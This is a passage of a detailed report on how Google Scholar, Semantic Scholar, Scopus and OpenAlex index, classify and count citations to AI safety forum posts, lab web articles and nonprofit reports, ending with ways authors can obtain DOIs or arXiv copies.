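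Google also needs references in a standard form, which should be a numbered list of formal citations, without commentary, under a heading such as "References". If a post cites its sources through hyperlinks in the text, the software can extract little from it, so Google Scholar could list the post and still miss most of the citations in it.

According to its *Publisher Support*, Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work into one entry. Citations to any version then count together, which also helps the work rank higher in search results. Google Scholar treats the publisher's full text as the primary version if it can process that text. This rule does not specify which copy is primary for a forum post with no publisher.

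### What forum users found

Alignment Forum posts have appeared in Google Scholar for years. Around the end of 2019, when LessWrong was preparing a community review of posts from 2018, one user reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum copy of at least one of their posts. It listed no citations to the post, so the user attributed its inclusion to the page's formatting. Another participant thought that LessWrong might have too little scholarly content to qualify for indexing but that the Alignment Forum might succeed. These were impressions from a short conversation, and nobody counted how many posts were indexed.

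In November 2022, EA Forum users discussed the indexing in a thread titled *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*. One of them searched Google Scholar for everything on the forum's site and got about 48 results, though the forum had thousands of posts. Some entries had the wrong titles.

One user, who worked in search engine optimisation, thought that Google had recognised some posts as scholarly but, without tags, had to guess their titles from the page. Another thought that Google had found the posts because academic articles cited them. The first explanation better accounts for the wrong titles, and one Alignment Forum post appeared without any listed citations, so citations are not always necessary. The second could still be right about some of the 48, since Google Scholar also creates entries for documents it has found only in reference lists.

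According to Google's guidelines, the software often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. If it recorded the forum's name as the title of many posts, it could have discarded most of them, which might explain why the total was so small. Nobody in the thread tested this.

JP Addison, a developer of the EA Forum, already had code that would add the tags to every post. He hesitated because most of the forum's content isn't academic, and he did not want Google to treat the tags as spam. The search specialist was more than 90 percent confident that Google would ignore any content it considered unscholarly, but had only professional experience as evidence. On November 13, 2022, Addison replied that he was willing to deploy the code on that advice, though he would have liked stronger evidence.

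His reply shows that the code existed, but not that the EA Forum uses it now. In a later discussion, LessWrong users were still proposing tags for their site. Anyone can check whether a forum uses the tags now by searching a post's page source for "citation_title". The author tag is also worth checking, because a forum that fills it with usernames will pass Google's test but list its posts under names that academics don't recognise.

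The writer Gwern Branwen had already tried tags on gwern.net, his website of long essays. He added them around the end of 2019, expecting to wait months for any effect, and by about 2023 he credited them with getting the site into Google Scholar. He had copied them from websites by the physicist Michael Nielsen, which he knew appeared in Google Scholar. He was not sure which tags were necessary, but his set included all three that Google requires.

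This is the best evidence that tags work on a site with no institution behind it, but it is a single case. Branwen also created a Google Scholar profile at about the same time, as a backup, and that may have helped. His site also differs from a forum in ways that matter to Google's software, because nearly everything on it is by one author and many of the essays have formal references. A forum that added the same tags might get more of its posts listed under their correct titles, but the rule about scholarly content might still exclude many of its posts.

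### Why Google Scholar counts are hard to reproduce

Some AI safety posts are in Google Scholar, but it is hard to tell how many. Google offers no API for running thousands of searches or downloading the results, and it does not publish a list of the websites Google Scholar covers. Kinney and colleagues compared 15 providers of scholarly data, and Google Scholar was the only one still running whose size they listed as a question mark.

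Semantic Scholar releases a snapshot of its data every month, so a researcher can name the snapshot used for a count and others can repeat the search on it. A researcher using Google Scholar can record the search terms and date, but nobody can search the index as it was that day. Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but it usually takes six to nine months to update an existing entry, and it can take several years on very large sites. Articles can also drop out of the index if their site is slow or unavailable when the crawler returns.

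According to Google Scholar, the number of results at the top of a search page is usually an estimate from a small fraction of the index, meant to help users narrow their searches. A search limited to one site also covers only primary versions. If Google Scholar has grouped the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of a post and made the LessWrong copy primary, a search of the Alignment Forum will leave the post out. For both reasons, the figure of 48 EA Forum posts shows that Google Scholar had indexed some of the forum's posts in November 2022, but it could be well off the true number.

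Google recommends that website owners use a different test, searching for several dozen articles by title and counting how many appear. The test also suits researchers because it gives a coverage rate for a defined set of documents, and another person can repeat it with the same titles. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate. If a researcher drew 50 Alignment Forum posts at random and found 20 of them, the estimated coverage rate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 to 54 percent. Narrowing that to five points either side would take about 370 titles, each looked up by hand.

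The test can also understate coverage, because a title search misses any post that Google has listed under the wrong title. The EA Forum thread shows that this has happened. Also searching for a distinctive sentence from the post would catch some of these cases. As with OpenAlex, researchers should draw the titles at random, since citations and extra copies could help Google find well-known posts.

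### The three sample documents under both sets of rules

Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" probably has no full record in Semantic Scholar. All the known copies are web pages, so the crawler has no PDF to collect, and no partner sends metadata for the forums. Turner could typeset the post as a paper and submit the PDF, but the system might reject it because of the site that hosts it.

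The post has a reasonable chance of being indexed in Google Scholar. Its text is free to read, so the missing abstract shouldn't matter, and Google Scholar includes at least one other Alignment Forum post. The entry could still be poor. Google might list the author as TurnTrout, and because the post has no reference list, the software would probably record none of the sources that Turner links to. The copies on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and Turner's own site could be merged into one entry or listed separately, and separate entries are more likely if only his own site gives his real name. His corrections of November 2022 and September 2023 would have taken months to reach an existing entry.

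*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has the same problem in Semantic Scholar, because Lindsey and colleagues published it only as a web page. A search might still find a bare entry, created because other papers cite it. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by contrast, has probably had a full record since its arXiv copy appeared in May 2026.

Of the three documents, Lindsey and colleagues' article is probably the best suited to Google Scholar. The *Transformer Circuits* site consists mostly of research articles, and this one has a clear title, named authors, a date and a list of references. The interactive diagrams should not interfere with indexing as long as the text is ordinary HTML and the file is under five megabytes. If the page also has the three required tags, Google's software would not need to guess the bibliographic details.

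Coverage of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the hardest to predict because it depends on which files METR provides. METR published the full text of its March review as PDFs. If it did the same in October, Semantic Scholar's crawler could in principle collect the file, provided Semantic Scholar accepts METR's website as a source and the PDF looks enough like a paper. Without a PDF, the review is in the same position as Turner's post.

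Google Scholar probably counts the review as a technical report. It excludes book reviews, but this review assesses a company's safety evidence. Authorship could be a bigger problem, because Google requires a named first author and a report issued in an organisation's name may not have one. Google also treats a PDF as a separate document unless a tag on its summary page points to it, so METR's March review, with a summary page and two PDFs, could have produced three entries. Google might instead have merged the two PDFs as versions of one work, and a reader could then miss the appendix on what Anthropic had changed between them.

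## Scopus: publications selected by a committee

Elsevier chooses which journals, book series and conferences Scopus covers, then indexes what they publish. Scopus therefore cannot list an individual forum post the way Google Scholar can if its software is able to read the page.

Elsevier launched Scopus in 2004, and the database now draws on more than 7,000 publishers. Elsevier acts on the advice of an independent Content Selection and Advisory Board, an international group of researchers with experience as journal editors. According to Elsevier's *Scopus Content*, which gives figures for November 2026, people can suggest only serial titles (journals, book series and conference series) to the board.

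### What a title needs

A journal must meet five technical requirements before the board will look at it. AI safety outlets would struggle with several of them.

| Requirement | Forums, company sites and nonprofit report pages |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed content and a public description of the review process | Forums have comments and votes; companies and nonprofits decide for themselves what to release |
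| Regular publication and an ISSN, the code that identifies a serial | Posts and reports appear when they are ready, with no issues or schedule |
| A publication history | Most could show one |
| English titles and abstracts | Many forum posts have no abstract |
| A public statement on publication ethics and malpractice | The operators would have to write one |

An outlet could fix most of this with some paperwork. Peer review is the main obstacle, because a forum that held every post until referees approved it would lose the speed that attracts its authors.

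The board then judges the remaining titles on editorial policy, content, standing, punctuality and online availability. Standing includes how often articles in Scopus cite the journal. The board assesses each outlet as a whole, so the lab-meeting notes on the *Transformer Circuits* site would count against the long articles published there.

About a third of the titles suggested each year, roughly 1,200, meet the technical requirements, and the board accepts half of those, or about one suggestion in six. The figures in Elsevier's March 2023 *Content Coverage Guide* imply a higher acceptance rate of about one in four.

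The other routes suit grey literature no better. The board reviews a book publisher's entire list, so a nonprofit could not submit one book-length report. Scopus holds some stand-alone reports, but Elsevier's policy describes no way to suggest one. Trade journals come closest to an exception, since they seldom use referees and Scopus includes those of their articles it considers scientifically relevant. But the database had only 192 active trade journals in March 2023, and the guide lists newsletters among the serials that Scopus does not cover.

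### Preprints sit in a separate tab

Elsevier began adding preprints to Scopus in 2021, starting with arXiv and three servers for chemistry, biology and medicine. SSRN followed that September, according to NISO's *Scopus Expands to include SSRN Preprints* (2021). Upstream, a blog about open research, pointed out that preprints at first appeared only on author profiles and not in document searches.

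Scopus searches now cover preprints from 2017 onward. According to *Additional search results*, an Imperial College London library guide, a search opens on a tab called "Documents", and preprints have their own tab. The result count on the "Documents" tab therefore excludes preprints. Anyone counting AI safety preprints has to open the preprint tab, much as an OpenAlex user has to ask for the expansion corpus.

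Elsevier also excludes preprints from Scopus's publication counts, citation counts and h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations. According to an Elsevier support page from August 2024, *What are preprints?*, Scopus does not record citations made or received by preprints, and does not link a preprint to its published version. A paper with an arXiv copy and a conference version therefore has two unconnected entries. Scopus's AI tools, which answer questions from its abstracts, do not use preprints.

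The support page adds that Scopus shows preprints only for authors who already have a peer-reviewed publication in the database. Elsevier's current policy applies this rule to author profiles, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the preprint tab. If it does, Scopus would hide the work of newcomers who have written only preprints.

Scopus may be missing other preprints as well. Digital Scholarship (2023) reported that it had 1.8 million from seven servers as of June 2023, and Elsevier's November 2026 figure is "2M+". arXiv alone has received well over 200,000 papers a year in that period, so either the newer figure is very imprecise or Scopus leaves out a great many preprints.

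Scopus can also start placing a journal's papers in its preprint collection when the journal changes how it works. In 2023, the life sciences journal eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. Scopus has treated everything eLife has published since then as a preprint, although referees still review the papers.

### Which AI safety papers get in, and when

Most AI safety research in the Documents tab probably comes from conferences. Conference papers made up over 12 percent of Scopus in March 2023, and Elsevier focuses its conference coverage on fields such as computer science, where much of the research is published at conferences. Scopus covers only proceedings that print full papers, so it leaves out workshops that publish no proceedings or only abstracts.

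Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a July 2024 copy of Scopus kept by a German bibliometrics centre. The copy included ICLR, ICML, AAAI and ACL, which all publish some AI safety work. But the researchers could not match three of the conferences they wanted, including NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, and replaced them with others.

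Scopus may still cover NeurIPS, although Gnewuch and Ruas failed to match the conference. TU Dresden's library record for the NeurIPS proceedings, *Advances in neural information processing systems*, lists an ISSN and a Scopus number, at least for volumes up to 2015. Gnewuch and Ruas also failed to match ECCV, a computer vision conference. Springer publishes ECCV papers in a book series, so Scopus may file them under the name of the series. A researcher who searches by conference name could therefore miss a major venue that Scopus covers.

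A safety workshop can improve its chances of being indexed in Scopus by publishing through an established series. PMLR, which publishes ICML's papers, has an ISSN and accepts proposals for workshop volumes if the organisers describe how they reviewed the papers.

Some preprints never reach a conference or journal. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) traced computer science preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and found that about 77 percent later appeared in peer-reviewed venues, nearly half of those in journals and about a third in conferences. The share for AI safety could be quite different, and Scopus covers only the venues it has accepted.

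Papers that Scopus accepts appear there late. Elsevier's guide gives an average of two to three weeks between publication on the publisher's site and a full Scopus entry. *Scopus Indexing Delays of Articles Published in Major Pharmacy Practice Journals* measured a median delay of 36 days, with 91 percent of the articles indexed within ten weeks. Pharmacy journals are a poor stand-in for AI conferences, which release thousands of papers at once, but the wait before publication matters more. If an author posts a paper on arXiv in January, when ICML takes submissions, and presents it at the conference in July, it will reach the Documents tab about six months or more after people could first read it. Some conferences take far longer. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the July 2024 data for some of the conferences they studied stopped at 2022.

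New journals wait even longer, because the board only considers journals with a publication history. When the board accepts a title, Scopus adds its content from the previous four years, so AI safety papers from 2022 could first appear in Scopus in 2026.

### How five databases label the same articles

Elsevier's staff assign each document's type, whereas OpenAlex relied until July 2026 mostly on labels from its sources. Haupka, Culbert and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science*, measured how much such differences matter. They took copies of five databases dating from December 2022 to September 2023 and matched DOIs to find the 9.6 million publications from 2012 to 2022 that all five held. For items in journals, they sorted each database's labels into research (articles and reviews) and editorial material (such as letters, editorials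 and corrections).

| Database | Publications with a DOI, 2012–2022 | Share with a document type | Editorial share of the common items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 69.5 million | 100% | 0.5% |
| Semantic Scholar | 56.3 million | 37% | 5.8% |
| Scopus | 31.9 million | 100% | 9.7% |
| Web of Science | 23.5 million | 100% | 11.9% |
| PubMed | 12.7 million | nearly 100% | 7.7% |

OpenAlex classified 99.5 percent of the common items as articles. Scopus classified about 80 percent as articles, nearly 10 percent as reviews, and most of the rest as letters, notes or editorials. Haupka and colleagues suggest that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar had coarser types because they relied on Crossref's. Filtering for articles at that time would have given different results in OpenAlex and Scopus for the same documents.

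OpenAlex has since added separate types for reviews and preprints (May 2024) and its rule-based classifier (2026), so the gap should now be smaller.

The comparison also can't show which database was right, because Haupka and colleagues had no verified set of labels to check against. Staff make classification errors too. Their paper cites an earlier analysis that found about 17 percent of Web of Science publications had the wrong type. Since every item had to be in PubMed, the sample leans heavily towards medicine and biology. Web-only articles without DOIs could not appear in it.

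### The case for selection, and its cost

The main argument for a committee is that it sets a minimum standard. Anyone can register a DOI, so a catalogue that harvests every registered document will also collect articles from journals that print anything for a fee. Rew (2026), one of the board's subject chairs, says the aims of the board's policies include re-evaluating journals and countering publication fraud on an "industrial scale". Software monitors every journal in Scopus for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the number of articles. If the board re-evaluates a journal, Scopus stops adding its articles until the review is over.

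Selection also helps with metadata. Scopus has delivery agreements with its publishers, so it seldom has to infer a title or author from a web page. Elsevier's staff research the variants of each institution's name, which should make a lab's indexed papers easier to count than in OpenAlex, where many records have lost their affiliations. Elsevier also publishes a free list of the titles Scopus covers and updates it monthly, so a researcher can state exactly which journals a count includes.

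The standard, however, applies to outlets and only loosely to individual documents. The University of Sheffield Library warns that some material in Scopus, such as conference papers, may not have been peer reviewed. When the board drops a journal, the articles already in Scopus normally stay. An article in a trade magazine can be included without any review, while Anthropic's sabotage risk report is ineligible despite its two reviews.

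Selection by committee can also delay coverage of good outlets. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) examined documents from 2006 that Google Scholar ranked as highly cited. Scopus lacked 87 of them, about half because it had not yet begun to cover the journal or conference. In engineering and computer science it lacked only 2.5 percent, so it missed little of the highly cited work published through journals and conferences in AI safety's parent field.

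The loss is probably much larger for work published elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that OpenAI and others publish mostly through their own channels. They found that the share of papers with industry funding at the conferences they studied fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving their publications elsewhere, but warn that the fall doesn't necessarily mean industry has a smaller presence in AI research. Scopus data alone can't show whether a company is doing less research or publishing it on its own site.

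Scopus is a reasonable source for measuring how much AI safety research has appeared in established venues, and its selectivity is an advantage there. It is a poor source for measuring how much research the field produces, because researchers often publish on a forum or website for reasons that have little to do with quality.

### The three sample documents in Scopus

Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" is probably missing from both the Documents and Preprints tabs. A DOI would get it into OpenAlex but not into Scopus, which does not cover the forum. If Turner put a copy on arXiv, it could appear among the preprints, without a citation count. To reach the Documents tab, he would have to publish a version in a venue that Scopus covers. It could well count as an "article" there, because Scopus's definition includes opinion as well as original research.

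*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is probably missing too, since Scopus would first have to accept the *Transformer Circuits* site as a serial. The article might still appear among Scopus's "secondary documents", items that indexed papers cite but Scopus does not index.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has probably been in Scopus's Preprints tab since its arXiv copy appeared in May 2026. Scopus would not count any citations to it there.

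Scopus cannot include METR's review of Anthropic's risk report while it is only a page on METR's website. If a journal that Scopus covers published it, Elsevier's staff would probably label it a "note", the type for discussion and commentary. It would not be a "review", which in Scopus means a survey of earlier research.

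## What happens to citations of posts and reports

An AI safety paper can cite both a forum post and a journal article, but a database may count only the citation to the article. People often use citation counts to judge how much a document has influenced later research, so if a database ignores citations to a post, the post looks as though nobody built on it.

### From a reference list to a link

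Software can match a paper's references only once it has the list. OpenAlex takes the list from Crossref, PubMed or whichever source supplied the paper's record, according to OpenAlex's *Citations*. If the paper is open access, OpenAlex can also read the references from the PDF, which helps because many Crossref records include none. Semantic Scholar gets much of its citation data from PDFs. In either database, a post that an author only hyperlinks in the text will probably never reach the matching step.

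The software then looks for a DOI in each reference. OpenAlex rates matches by DOI as highly reliable and matches by title, authors and other details as less so. A web-only article can be matched only in the second way. Kinney and colleagues report that in 2023 Semantic Scholar used fuzzy matching, which accepts titles and names that are close but not identical. Fuzzy matching can handle a typing error, but a reference that names Alex Turner looks quite different from a record that lists the author as TurnTrout.

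Reference matching is incomplete even for ordinary papers. Saier, Luan and Färber write in *A Blocking-Based Approach to Enhance Large-Scale Reference Linking* that the methods described in the literature can link only about half of papers' references.

Software can also link a reference to the wrong work. Bal (2026) told other OpenAlex users in *Indexed articles are missing from the database* that some reference lists pointed to works that no longer existed. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University then compared one article with its OpenAlex record. The article has 12 references, mostly to books, but OpenAlex listed 16. The software had matched four of the books to reviews of them, including three that it matched to two reviews each. It had missed one reference, and two links led to records that OpenAlex no longer had.

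Schubert suspected that the software favours candidates with DOIs, which book reviews have more often than books. He picked the article from a list of faulty records, so it can't show how common such errors are. Forum posts usually have no DOI, so a registered paper with the same title as a post could receive the post's citations.

### When nothing matches

OpenAlex drops any reference to a work it has no record of. The citing paper's reference list in OpenAlex is then one item shorter, and the citation is not counted for the cited post.

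A later copy with a DOI may not recover all of a web article's earlier citations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was only on the web for two years, and papers cited it during that time. Now that it has an arXiv copy, OpenAlex could match those references by title, but OpenAlex does not explain on its help page whether it rechecks old reference lists when it adds a new work. The article's date could also affect its "field-weighted citation impact", which OpenAlex calculates by dividing a work's citations by the average for works of the same year, type and subfield. This measure counts only citations from the year of publication and the next three years, so if OpenAlex dates the article to 2026, it will exclude citations from 2024 and 2025.

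When a reference matches no paper in its database, Semantic Scholar probably keeps the reference but doesn't count it toward anyone's citations. Kinney and colleagues do not explain what happens to these references. However, the *get_paper* documentation for PyS2, an independent tool for downloading Semantic Scholar data, describes an option to include "unknown references". Semantic Scholar also reports more references for papers than it links to other papers.

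Scopus lists unmatched references as secondary documents. According to Elsevier's support page *What are Scopus secondary documents?*, these also include items that Scopus cannot match with certainty because the data are incomplete or wrong. Users can find them through a link above the search results but cannot open them or read an abstract. Elsevier does not say on that page whether they count towards an author's totals.

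Users can still see which papers cite a secondary document. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Finding citing articles* gives the example of *Good Economics for Hard Times*, a book by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo. An ordinary Scopus search does not find the book, but it appears in the list of secondary documents, which leads to the papers that cite it. Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" should appear there too if a paper in Scopus cites it.

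Google Scholar goes furthest, because a citation alone can create an entry in the main search results. According to its *Search Help*, results marked "citation" are works that scholarly articles refer to but that Google has not found online. Users can't click on them, and can hide them by unticking a box. A post can therefore be listed even if Google's crawler has never read it. Martin Eve also reported, in *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article* (2014), that a cited blog post appeared as an article in his profile.

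Links between posts probably don't count as citations in Google Scholar. One participant in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* believed that Google treats any link to an article as a citation, but Google's help page mentions only references in scholarly articles.

Because these entries depend on what citing authors typed, one post can have several entries. Anne-Wil Harzing, who develops software for analysing citations, calls them "stray citations" in *Google Scholar*, on her website. She traces most to misspelt names or titles, wrong page numbers, or mistakes by Google's software. Each stray entry typically has only a few citations. Scopus has the same problem. Erasmus University Rotterdam warns that Scopus does not correct errors in reference lists, so a wrong page number can produce a secondary document for an article that Scopus already indexes.

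Forum posts are especially easy to split into separate entries because papers may cite the same post under the author's real name or username, and from any of several sites. Authors can fix some of this by merging the entries. In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, Gwern Branwen says he periodically does this for his own work on Google Scholar. Merging requires a Google Scholar profile, which many pseudonymous forum users probably don't have.

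### A paper with 50 references

Suppose a conference paper on AI safety has 50 references. Forty cite papers with DOIs that all four databases hold, and ten cite web-only articles. All four databases index the conference paper and parse its reference list without error. Google Scholar has found four of the web-only articles online, and the other three databases have no records of any.

| Database | References on the paper's record | Credit for each of the 40 papers | Credit for each of the 10 web-only articles |
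|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 40 | One citation | None |
| Semantic Scholar | Probably 50, with 40 linked | One citation | Probably none |
| Scopus | 50 | One citation | One citing paper, shown under a secondary document |
| Google Scholar | Does not show a count | One citation | One citation, on a full entry for four of them and a "citation" entry for six |

A fifth of the paper's references are to web-only articles, but its OpenAlex record omits them. The record lists 40 references, all to conventional papers, so a reader could easily conclude that the paper did not draw on forums or company sites.

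Suppose a second paper cites the same ten articles but lists three of them under usernames where the first paper used real names. Google Scholar could then have 13 entries for the ten articles, seven with two citations each and six with one. Scopus could split its secondary documents in the same way.

The result also depends on where the citing paper appears. If the first paper were only an arXiv preprint, Scopus would record none of the 50 citations in it, not even those to conventional papers, because it leaves out citations from preprints. OpenAlex could still extract the 40 from the PDF.

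### How many references databases link

The largest comparison of reference data in OpenAlex and its subscription rivals is *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024), by Culbert, Hobert and colleagues. They matched DOIs to find 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that all three databases held, then counted "source references", which are references to works in the same database. The table gives averages per publication for references to works from 1996 to 2022.

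| | Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 38.2 | 38.1 | Not recorded |
| Source references | 31.2 | 33.4 | 31.8 |
| Share linked | 81.6% | 87.6% | About 83%, using the others' totals |

OpenAlex therefore lacked about six references per publication that Web of Science and Scopus had recorded. A paper with 50 references would lose about eight on average, so the record with 40 in the invented example would not look unusual.

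OpenAlex linked references about as well as the other two databases, although it held more than three times as many works as either. Its extra works evidently included few of the documents that these publications cite. Culbert and colleagues also suggest that OpenAlex's matching software may miss references to works the database holds. They did not check individual matches or compare the totals with the printed reference lists.

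The study can't show how many of the six missing references were to grey literature. Some were probably books or journal articles that the software failed to match. The data also date from 2023, and OpenAlex added about 151 million references in a single update in spring 2024.

OpenAlex discards the full text of references it can't match. Culbert and colleagues point out that, without this text, nobody can apply a better matching method to those references or study them as a group. Researchers therefore can't use OpenAlex's reference data to find out how often papers cite forum posts.

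Semantic Scholar's data give a rough indication of how many references go unlinked. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, compared the two databases on about 37.5 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023. Semantic Scholar counted 994 million references in these articles and linked 897 million, leaving about 10 percent unlinked. OpenAlex, which counts only linked references, had 983 million.

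Haupka's totals imply that about 19 percent of references were unlinked in the social sciences, compared with 7 to 9 percent in the life, health and physical sciences. Social scientists probably cite more books and reports, which are harder to match. However, some publishers withhold their reference lists, and Haupka's figures do not separate those references from ones that matched nothing. His sample also leaves out conference papers and preprints, where most AI safety papers appear.

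### Counting citations to blogs and forums

When blog posts have DOIs, ordinary citation data can show which works cite them. Rogue Scholar, an archive that gives science blog posts DOIs, announced in August 2025 that it had found 1,370 citations to posts in its collection. It collects the citations weekly from a Crossref service that lists the works citing a given DOI.

| Citing works | Citations | Share of the total |
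|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 648 | 47.3% |
| Blog posts | 460 | 33.6% |
| Preprints | 117 | 8.5% |
| Book chapters | 117 | 8.5% |
| Conference proceedings | 12 | 0.9% |
| Whole books | 7 | 0.5% |
| Anything else | 9 | 0.7% |

Nearly half of the citations to blog posts came from journal articles, so authors and editors accept blog posts as references. Another third came from other blog posts, so a database that excludes blogs would miss them. That share would probably be even higher on the AI safety forums, where authors constantly link to one another's posts. But Rogue Scholar reports that only about 5 percent of its posts include references, so many links between blogs also go uncounted.

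Crossref can match a blog post's web address in a reference list to the post's DOI. This allowed Rogue Scholar to find 22 citations to *Open Access News*, a blog that ran from 2003 to 2010 and joined the archive only in 2025. The matching works only if the reference list includes the address or DOI and the publisher has made the list openly available through Crossref.

These conditions probably explain part of the very low figure for proceedings. Some machine learning conferences do not register DOIs for their papers, so Crossref has no reference lists for them. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite instead of Crossref, so the service is also likely to miss many citations in arXiv preprints. The same method would miss much of the literature most likely to cite the Alignment Forum.

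Researchers can also count citations to posts without DOIs. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, searched Scopus for references to the blogs of the London School of Economics, which employed him to study their effect. He found more than 800 journal articles and books that cited them, and the number had grown each year. More than 80 percent were from the social sciences. He also used software to collect the web addresses from the references and identify the most cited posts. Six papers had cited one of these, a 2011 post by Jason Priem on how academics use Twitter.

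Searches of arXiv and the web found no similar count for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, a LessWrong user asked for the site's most cited posts, and the answer linked to a single analysis from late 2023. That analysis ranks posts by links from other LessWrong posts and doesn't measure how often academic papers cite them.

Arrebola's method would work for the forums. A researcher could search Scopus's reference lists for the web addresses of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and their mirror sites, although this would miss citations in preprints. To include preprints, the researcher could search for the same addresses in the bibliographies of S2ORC, Semantic Scholar's collection of open access full texts. S2ORC held about 810,000 computer science papers in January 2023. Google Scholar would be much harder to use because it shows at most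 1,000 results per search.

Either count would be a minimum because some authors give only a post's title and others cite the arXiv version if there is one. The researcher would also need to read a sample of the citing passages, because a paper may cite a LessWrong post as a source of ideas or as an example of what people say online.

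## Giving posts and reports a DOI or an arXiv copy

Authors can help databases find their work by getting a DOI for a post, putting a copy on arXiv, or publishing a version in a journal. Page tags can help a post get into Google Scholar, but they are not enough to bring a web-only article into OpenAlex or Scopus. An organisation can register a blog post with Crossref for 25 cents without changing its text, while some forum authors have spent about 100 hours turning one post into an arXiv paper.

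### DOIs through Rogue Scholar

Rogue Scholar, the science blog archive that Martin Fenner launched in 2023, is probably the easiest source of DOIs for a blog. By June 2026 it held 50,000 posts from 192 blogs (Rogue Scholar, 2026). The Rogue Scholar overview lists tutorials, opinion pieces and literature reviews among the posts the archive covers, so informal AI safety writing would fit well.

To join Rogue Scholar, a blog needs a feed, a file that lists its posts in a format software can read. The feed has to contain the full text, and the posts need a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit (Di Giambattista, 2023, *The OpenCitations blog posts are now archived on Rogue Scholar with DOIs*). Rogue Scholar's software reads the feed, stores each post and registers a DOI for it with Crossref. Rogue Scholar says this now happens within minutes of an author publishing or updating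 a post.

Rogue Scholar also keeps copies of posts, because a DOI is of little use if the page behind it disappears. The Internet Archive has stored its content since October 2023. In April 2026, Rogue Scholar described plans to bundle each blog's posts by year into downloadable files that other repositories could also hold.

Crossref uses the service for its own blog. Its staff first uploaded a metadata file by hand for each post, but within a few months they found this laborious and error-prone. They then built a feed with each post's proposed DOI, its full text, and its authors with their ORCID iDs (permanent identifiers for researchers). They also gave DOIs to all their older posts, so a site that starts late can still get DOIs for its earlier posts.

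The archive is free for authors and readers, according to Front Matter, which runs it. Running it costs about €4,000 a year plus a great deal of unpaid work. The €4,000 comes to less than €2 per new post at the current rate of about 180 a month. However, a third of the archive comes from a single blog that ended in 2010. A busy forum could easily double the number of new posts each month, and the service depends on unpaid work.

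Licensing would also be harder for a forum than for a blog with one author, because every contributor would have to agree to CC-BY. Authors with their own sites could join without the forum. Turner has a copy of "Reward is not the optimization target" on his website, so he could get a DOI for it if the site met the conditions. But Crossref might link few of the post's existing citations to that DOI, because it matches them by web address and papers that cite the LessWrong copy give a different one.

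### Registering directly with Crossref

An organisation that joins Crossref can register its own documents. Crossref charges $0.25 for a record of "posted content", its category for preprints and similar documents, so 100 web articles would cost $25 on top of membership. Most of Crossref's registration fees will drop in January 2027.

Permanence is the harder requirement. Crossref expects posted content to sit on a "stewarded host platform", and its terms require members to make their best efforts to find an outside archive that would take over if they stopped hosting the content. METR or Anthropic could probably arrange this easily. The format of the *Transformer Circuits* articles is not an obstacle, since *Distill* registered DOIs for interactive articles of the same kind.

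Crossref's metadata are open, so anyone can check whether a particular AI safety forum, lab or nonprofit registers DOIs. Searching for its name as publisher should find documents it registered itself. This could miss posts registered through Rogue Scholar, because Front Matter is the Crossref member for most of those, but searching for a few of the organisation's titles may find them. DataCite needs a separate search. Old posts can also receive DOIs later, as happened on Crossref's blog.

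### The new blog type and OpenAlex's labels

Until July 2026 Crossref had no category for blog posts, so Rogue Scholar registered them as posted content, the general category that also covers preprints. Crossref's *Metadata deposit schema 5.5.0* (2026), which defines the metadata members can submit, added "blog" and "poster" as subtypes of posted content. Rogue Scholar switched to the new subtype on July 13 and will update its older posts over time, according to Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar supports Crossref schema 5.5* (2026). Citation software can now identify a reference as a blog post and format it accordingly.

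The same schema removed "report" and "working paper" as subtypes of posted content, because Crossref now has separate record types for them that can hold more detail. A nonprofit should therefore register a formal report as a report and keep the blog subtype for shorter pieces.

Rogue Scholar began registering a DOI for each whole blog in April 2026. Neither Crossref nor DataCite had a suitable type for blogs, so it registered them as journals. A database that relied on this label would treat the blogs as journals.

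OpenAlex harvests Crossref's records but, as of August 2026, has no type for blog posts. It may label a post registered as posted content an "article", its default type. Preprints use the same Crossref category, but OpenAlex reserves the "preprint" type for articles whose main copy is in a preprint repository, and a blog is not one. Mantena reports that the number of preprints in OpenAlex fell from 10.1 million to 9.3 million when the new rules took effect, and some of the works that lost the label may have been blog posts.

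Anyone looking for blog posts in OpenAlex should therefore avoid filtering by type. Rogue Scholar gives each blog its own DOI prefix, the part before the slash (Rogue Scholar, 2025), so searching for that prefix should find the blog's posts however OpenAlex classifies them.

A DOI should also give the post a bare record in Semantic Scholar, but it would make little difference to the post's coverage in Google Scholar or Scopus. A DOI also doesn't make people cite a post. Rogue Scholar acknowledges that scholarly authors rarely cite blogs, and attributes this to the authors' habits more than to any technical barrier.

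### The case for arXiv copies

An arXiv copy gets a document into more databases than a blog DOI does. All four databases include arXiv papers, but Scopus keeps them in its preprint tab.

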